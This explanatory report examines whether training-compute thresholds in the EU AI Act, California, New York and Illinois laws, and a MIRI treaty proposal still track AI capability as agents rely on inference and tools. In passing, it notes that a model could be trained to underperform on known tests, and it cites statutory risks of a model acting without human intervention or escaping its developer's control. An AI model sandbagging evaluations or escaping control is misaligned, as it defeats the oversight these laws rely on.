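# Do training-compute and GPU-count thresholds still track AI capability when agents work through tools and orchestration?

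## What does a compute threshold count, and why was training compute chosen?

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations or chips above which a law or proposal applies duties or limits to an AI model or its developer. The best-known thresholds are the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Both refer to the operations used to train a model. That made sense when nearly all of a model's capability came from training. Today a good deal of it comes afterwards, when software runs the trained model with tools, long reasoning and repeated attempts, and the training count doesn't include the operations this takes.

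### Operations, chips, models and agents

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP counts the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

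The A100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units). AI data centres also need CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each server Meta used to train its Llama 3 models held eight GPUs and two CPUs. Some thresholds apply to the hardware itself. Biden's order, for example, also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners ran on them. When a count mixes chip types, analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance.

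Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, after each batch of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Running the finished model is called inference.

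Heim and Koessler use "model" for the parameters and source code, and "system" for everything beyond them, such as the customer interface and calls to other models. They acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted distinction. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input before it chooses again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Orchestration is the coordination of many model calls, tools or agents to complete one task. Under Heim and Koessler's definition, the scaffold and orchestration belong to the system. A company can put the same model in a chat window or in a scaffold that runs fifty copies overnight, and its training compute stays the same.

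Arguments about agents and thresholds often conflate where an agent's work happens, how many operations it takes, and what makes the agent capable. For example, a test suite that an agent calls may run on a CPU and use a trivial number of FLOP, yet still be the reason the agent ends up with a working program.

### Two rules of thumb

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, two approximations do most of the work. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

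- training costs about 6 × N × D FLOP in total;
- running the model costs about 2 × N FLOP per token.

Both come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

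Meta's largest Llama 3 model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the European threshold. Running the model takes 2 × 405 × 10^9, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so processing about 12 trillion tokens uses another 10^25 FLOP. The two rules imply that total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, here about 47 trillion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that, for systems deployed at scale, inference compute can eventually exceed training compute by up to several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

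The training figure can also be calculated from the hardware. Meta reports about 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 GPUs during the main part of the run. At that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 67 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips, their speed in use and the length of the run could therefore check a declared total without seeing the model.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these models, N in the rules is the number of active parameters, as in the estimates of *ÜberWeb* (2026). Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the text in the model's context. With Llama's dimensions in their formula, that term adds about 4% to the compute needed to run the model at 8,000 tokens and about two thirds at 128,000. Agents tend to accumulate long histories, so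 for them 2N is closer to a lower bound than an estimate.

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the total. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute and developers fine-tune the same model many times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre that Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. The study concedes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

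### Scaling laws

A count of operations matters outside engineering because it predicts loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the developer splits the compute sensibly between model size and data. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, but the improvement was very regular, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

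The proviso about splitting turned out to matter a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and the other terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. Their fits imply that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. The field had been building models far too large for their data. To test this they trained Chinchilla with the compute budget of an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla won on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above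 Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP (6ND) | FLOP per token when run (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^11 |

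Three of these models are within a factor of 1.5 of each other in training compute, but the compute needed to run them differs by a factor of 35. Meta deliberately trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. That ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers depart from it because a small, overtrained model is cheap to run. The small Llama scored 69.4% on MMLU, slightly above Chinchilla, though it was tested after post-training, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. A compute total is therefore informative only with some assumption about how well the developer used the compute.

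Predictions from training compute can be very accurate within a single developer's recipe. Before pretraining its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta trained small models on budgets of at most 10^22 FLOP. It used them to estimate how compute affects loss on a test's correct answers, then added data from its older Llama 2 models to estimate how that loss relates to test accuracy. The extrapolated forecast for the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, was only slightly below the large model's actual accuracy.

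A regulator has a harder job than Meta had, because a threshold applies to models trained with many different recipes, and the capabilities of concern are not the ones the ARC Challenge tests. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that overall loss can fall smoothly with scale while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. Even so, the conventional scaling curves they tested predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%.

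Some abilities also appear suddenly. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

Scaling laws of this kind also cover only pretraining. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss as a possible limit in its own right in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that an operation in pretraining yields a different amount of capability from an operation in post-training.

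### Why lawmakers settled on training compute

Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest legal case. Three of the four work at the Institute for Law & AI. The fourth, Lennart Heim, also co-wrote the 2024 paper and the European study, so the agreement among these three works is less independent than it looks.

They argue that developers need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Training compute is a number developers already estimate when they plan a run, and cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, which gives outsiders something to check. It is also expensive enough to keep small developers below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low price of $1.80 per hour for an H100 and excluding staff and earlier experiments. At the speed Meta reached in practice, 10^25 FLOP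 would cost about $12 million. Either figure puts a university group or small start-up well below the threshold. But a fixed threshold exempts fewer developers as chips improve. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had done so by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote.

They also argue that a threshold is hard to dodge, since a developer who cuts training compute gets a worse model. This holds if the methods of training and use stay the same. But the same article acknowledges that developers could shift some spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system, which considerably weakens the argument.

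Pistillo and colleagues object to using capability tests instead of training compute to decide which models to regulate, because results shift with small changes in prompting, evaluators share no standard method, and a developer could train a model to underperform on a known test. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Evaluators can test a model only after the developer has built it.

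Heim and Koessler conclude from this that a threshold should be a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", never a measure of risk. They describe the reasoning as a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. A proxy that crude can justify asking a company to notify the authorities and test its model, but it can't determine which safeguards the model needs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft relies on the belief that bigger pretraining runs are the main source of progress, and that recent events have undermined this belief.

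### What "track capability" can mean

People who disagree about whether compute tracks capability are often asking different things of it. At least four readings are in play:

- Ranking models correctly: of any two models, the one with more training compute is the more capable.
- Catching every dangerous model: none of them falls below the line.
- Sparing harmless models: few of those above the line turn out to need no scrutiny.
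- Sorting to the nearest factor of ten: a 10^26 model belongs to a higher class than a 10^25 model, whatever the order within each class.

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with equal compute but differ clearly in capability, so training compute doesn't strictly rank models. That example doesn't undermine the coarser sorting of models into classes by factors of ten. Post-training is a bigger problem for that sorting, because Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and a factor of 20 is wider than a tenfold class.

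No general compute threshold has ever caught every dangerous model. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that was repurposed to look for toxic molecules and produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised models like this can need very little compute. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Erben and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. This requires compute to rank the leading models reasonably well, but it doesn't require a fixed link between 10^25 operations and any particular ability.

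When a compute threshold is used as a filter, false alarms matter much less than misses. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation, after which the regulator can relax its scrutiny. A dangerous model below the threshold never gets the evaluation that was supposed to make up for the crudeness of the compute count. Evidence about extra inference, tools and teams of agents therefore has to be judged separately against each of the four meanings. For example, a scaffold that improved every model equally would leave their ranking unchanged but make some models below the threshold dangerous.

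## Which rules depend on compute, and do any of them count inference?

Four laws now use training compute to decide which AI models they cover: the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. None of them counts the compute used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) overstates the case in claiming that every existing regime is triggered by training compute and that none attaches an obligation to inference. The claim overlooks the rules on hardware, the inference used to make training data, and the duties that continue to apply when a model is in use once a law covers it.

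### What the European Union counts

The EU sorts models using two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. A model above it that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

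The EU AI Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under Article 51, a model whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

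The Commission counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For 10^23, it counts compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, as Erben and colleagues had recommended. For 10^25, it uses a cumulative total, based on Recital 111 of the Act. The recital covers any activity meant to improve the model "prior to deployment" and gives pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as examples. The Commission's general rule is that providers should add up all the compute that helped make the model capable.

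Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training, so making it is inference. The Commission counts these operations even when the developer throws the output away. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. But providers may leave out the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
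- evaluations and red-teaming, where testers attack the model to find its weaknesses;
- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments;
- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Under these rules, inference can make up nearly all of a model's official training compute. Suppose a developer uses a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text, keeps the best tenth, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on it. With the usual approximations of 2N FLOP per token for running a model and 6ND for training one:

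generation: (8.1 × 10^11) × 10^13 ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Over 99% of the small model's total is inference, and the total is about four fifths of the systemic-risk threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model don't count, because of the exception for distillation. If the developer published the generated text, then on a literal reading the compute used to generate it wouldn't count either. The official total would fall by a factor of about 170 with no change to the model.

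The counting rules don't name reinforcement learning, but they cover it because it updates parameters. Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced in Open Future (2025), lists it as a way of training a model. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to produce many attempts for the software to score. Those attempts are inference that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the general rule should include them too. This matters particularly for agents, because training a model on long tasks with tools uses compute for the whole of every attempt.

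Providers can estimate the total from the model's architecture or from their hardware use. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. The Commission asks for an estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so a company could report 7.7 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that used 10^25.

The estimate is due before pretraining starts. Once a provider knows that a model will cross 10^25, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep counting after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. More reinforcement learning on a released model could therefore push its total past 10^25. This reading is in slight tension with the recital's phrase "prior to deployment". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice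 can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading.

These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

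### Modified models, and models below the line

Many companies that build agents start from somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

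A third of the original training compute of the 405-billion-parameter Llama is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the systemic-risk threshold, and at roughly $12 million per 10^25 FLOP, that much compute would cost about $15 million. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. For this model, not knowing the figure oddly makes the test about four times stricter. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking.

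Building a scaffold around somebody else's model adds nothing to the training compute this test measures, however much more the resulting product can do. The company that builds it may still be the provider of an AI system, in which case other parts of the Act apply, but the systemic-risk duties stay with whoever trained the model.

The Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after its scientific panel raises an alert. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the model's level of autonomy and scalability, "the tools it has access to", and the number of registered end-users. The annex also presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered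 business users in the EU have access to the model.

The European Commission writes in its Q&A on agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation. This is the closest any enacted compute regime comes to making deployment a trigger. But designation is a case-by-case decision about a model, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for autonomy or tool use that a developer could check in advance.

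The user criteria fit agents badly. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This is a sensible measure of a chatbot's influence, but a customer who runs thousands of agents still counts as one person.

A provider above the compute threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission strongly advises it to submit any information that bears on capability, including expected tool use and context length. Safeguards don't help at this stage, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model poses systemic risk even with them. The standard also changes over time, because the Commission defines "high impact" as matching or exceeding the most advanced models, not as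 a fixed level of ability.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the AI Act empowers it to adopt. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked systemic-risk criteria lower. The threshold was still 10^25 in October, when *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compared the European and American rules. The Commission might be able to use delegated acts to add an indicator based on inference, but the current presumption refers only to compute used for training.

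### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The total counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching number formats.

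California's definition mentions reinforcement learning, which the European counting rules don't, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could plausibly leave the compute used to generate training text out of its California total while including it in its European one. The compute for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is harder to leave out, because the training can't happen without them.

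A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If its annual gross revenue is also above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

Under this scheme, a company has duties as a frontier developer only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. A start-up that has trained such a model has some of these duties, while a company that earns billions from agents built on another firm's model has none.

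The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million test, according to Rijo. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it was signed on 6 July 2026 and is the first state law to require independent safety audits. The audits begin in 2028, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier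 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The version of the Illinois bill that passed its first chamber defined a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. Under that definition, as in California, someone who only runs a model is not a frontier developer.

Europe's compute threshold is a tenth of the states', so its rules cover many more models. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Rijo writes that far fewer were above 10^26.

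### Chips, clusters and a proposed treaty

Some rules apply to hardware. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold for computing clusters at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

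At half its peak speed, such a cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days, or perform 10^25 operations serving a finished model in a little over two days. The threshold applied to capacity regardless of how the cluster was used, so a company could reach it with hardware bought entirely for inference. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the four enacted laws has a cluster threshold.

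American export controls apply to individual chips. The Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, which its classifications 3A090 and 4A090 define by performance limits. A buyer can use a fast chip for training or for running agents, so the controls restrict both. Ansari points out that the controls assume officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect resale through third countries, and stop buyers from renting the same capacity in the cloud or combining many slower chips, and that nobody can currently verify these assumptions.

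The strictest compute lines are in a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose governance team wants countries to agree to stop work on superintelligence until there is a safe way to build it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, sets out its three thresholds:

- above 10^22 FLOP, a training run would need declaration, approval and oversight;
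- above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement would prohibit the run;
- above 10^23 FLOP, it would prohibit post-training.

A single H100 running at peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about four months. Gopher, Chinchilla and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would all have needed approval, and the largest Llama 3 used 38 times the compute limit above which training is prohibited.

MIRI's separate threshold for post-training is unusual. Europe and California count reinforcement learning in the same total as pretraining, so a moderate amount of it on top of a large model barely changes the sum. MIRI's threshold would apply to a developer who improved an existing model with 1% of the compute in the EU's systemic-risk threshold. That makes it better suited to a period when much of the improvement comes after pretraining.

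None of MIRI's three thresholds counts the compute used to run a finished model, and Ruiloba Portilla's study starts from the worry that developers could use inference to get around them. MIRI's proposal also limits chip clusters, which would constrain both inference and training.

### Ansari's claim against the texts

| Rule | Measure and number | What is counted | Main duties | Status, December 2026 | Inference in deployment |
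|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Compute that directly updates parameters | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force | Not counted |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | All compute that builds capability before deployment, including private synthetic data | Testing, risk assessment, incident reports, security | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Not counted; designation can weigh tools, autonomy and users |
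| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Safety framework, incident reports | In force | Not counted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Training compute | Safety framework, incident reports | Signed; effective January 2027 | Not counted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; more duties for large developers | Training compute | As in California, plus audits from 2028 | Signed; effective January 2027 | Not counted; risk summaries cover internal use |
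| 2023 US order | 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 per second | Training compute; cluster capacity | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 | Not counted; cluster line independent of use |
| US chip export controls | Performance of the chip | Chip specifications | Limits on exports | In force | Not counted; chips restricted for any use |
| MIRI proposal | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP; cluster limit | Training and post-training compute; chips | Approval or prohibition | Proposal | Not counted; cluster limit constrains it |

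Every entry in the last column begins with "not counted", so Ansari is right on that point. But *Beyond Training* offers too little evidence for the claim. Its table has only three entries: the EU Act, the revoked American order and a British code of practice. It omits the three state laws, which would have strengthened the argument. The British entry adds little support. Ansari's earlier hardware paper describes the UK's approach as voluntary testing by agreement with developers, which avoids the problem of outdated thresholds. That paper also describes the American cluster threshold, which doesn't measure training compute.

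The EU Act explicitly includes synthetic data generation, a use of inference before release, and the Commission counts even the discarded samples. *Beyond Training* marks the Act as "silent" on inference, which is wrong for these uses. The EU counts the inference developers use to generate training data they keep private, but no threshold counts the same inference if they sell it to customers.

Ansari lists four techniques, from a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The Commission's rules cover much of this list. They count fine-tuning by the provider towards the cumulative total, along with the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer merges into a model or uses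 to initialise it, which covers a good deal of reuse and expansion. They leave out most fine-tuning by other companies, because of the one-third test, and most distillation. They don't count any extra inference after release.

The claim is misleading about obligations. Once a model crosses the European compute threshold, the European Commission expects its provider to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's life. The Commission explains in its answers on the subject that these duties extend to the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A provider can't meet them with one test before release, because a new scaffold may change what the model can do.

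The state laws also apply to deployed models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's catastrophic risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Both can happen only once someone runs the model. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the storage, use and deployment of a frontier model as well as its development.

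Illinois also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). That could matter a lot for agents, since a developer can use many of them for its own research before it sells access. It is less certain that the EU's rules cover internal use. The EU guidelines treat a model used only inside a company as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

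Other European duties don't depend on compute. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement take effect in December 2027. These duties apply to running systems, so the AI Act does attach some obligations to inference. But they address deception and unfair treatment, and wouldn't lead anyone to check whether a group of agents had become capable of something dangerous.

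A company could train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, then run it with enough attempts and tools to match models above that threshold. The EU's systemic-risk duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model. *California SB 53* (2025) would not cover it, because the law's definition requires more than 10^26 operations. In the law's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

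## How well does training compute still predict what a model can do?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. That is far less than outsiders had assumed, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The models needed less compute because a developer can now train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, not because of tools or teams of agents. Anyone measuring what orchestration adds has to subtract this gain first.

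### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, gave the figure on the same day, Kaplan in his post on pacing AI development and McCandlish on the social network X. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This matters because California's total also includes reinforcement learning, so a figure for pretraining alone would have been little help in judging whether these models are above or below the state's threshold.

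"Most" leaves room for larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure Nesov's guess was 450 billion and 60. With the 6ND rule, the two guesses give:

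before: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

after: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both estimates are guesses, and an outsider can't tell from them whether the model exceeds California's threshold. Changing two assumptions that only Anthropic can check moves the estimate from three times the threshold to below it.

A single model above 10^26 is enough to bring Anthropic under California's law, even if all its other models are smaller. A company with no such model would fall outside the laws of all three states, even if it had billions in revenue and some of the world's strongest models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research.

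Anthropic's disclosure casts less doubt on the European threshold of 10^25, because a model would fall below it only by using less than a tenth of the amount Anthropic named. Anthropic described many of its models as using "considerably less" than 10^26, which could in principle mean less than a tenth, but Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4 is still seven times the European threshold. The EU's total also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which could push a model's official figure above the one Anthropic had in mind. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, so the disclosure supports a change the company already wanted.

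### How fast the requirement falls

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about a sixfold reduction per year.

They first needed a capability scale that covers several years, because most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability number C to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, so that a model scores about half marks when the two are equal. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute F:

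C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since every model in a family shares a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

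At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold every ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about fifteen months and 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. At the earlier estimate of roughly $12 million per 10^25 FLOP, the first tenfold drop would cut the computing bill from about $120 million to $12 million, even if chip prices stayed the same.

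A single compute threshold cannot keep covering both a fixed level of capability and only the leading models for long. Regulators would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep covering the same capability, whereas covering only the leading models means following the compute they use, which has usually required raising the threshold.

The figure of six is uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold saving a year, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from no saving to fiftyfold. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues don't know why the Llama 3.1 result is so different, and they are more suspicious of it.

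Estimates from other methods differ at least as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, who also worked on the sixfold estimate, guesses ten once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates sixty. One critic objected that this estimate rests mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve, but it matters less for a threshold, because a regulator needs to know how soon someone can match a large, inefficient model with a small, efficient one.

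| Estimate | Saving per year | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiments described by Epoch AI | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 only | 4× | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 20× | 9 months |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress* | 60× | 7 months |

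Even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold would be out of date within about three years, which isn't long compared with the time it takes to pass and amend a law.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some clearly don't. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. Using the Transformer instead of the LSTM was equivalent to having about six times the compute at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times at 10^17. Davidson's (2026) *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* notes that scale-dependent methods can even do harm in small runs.

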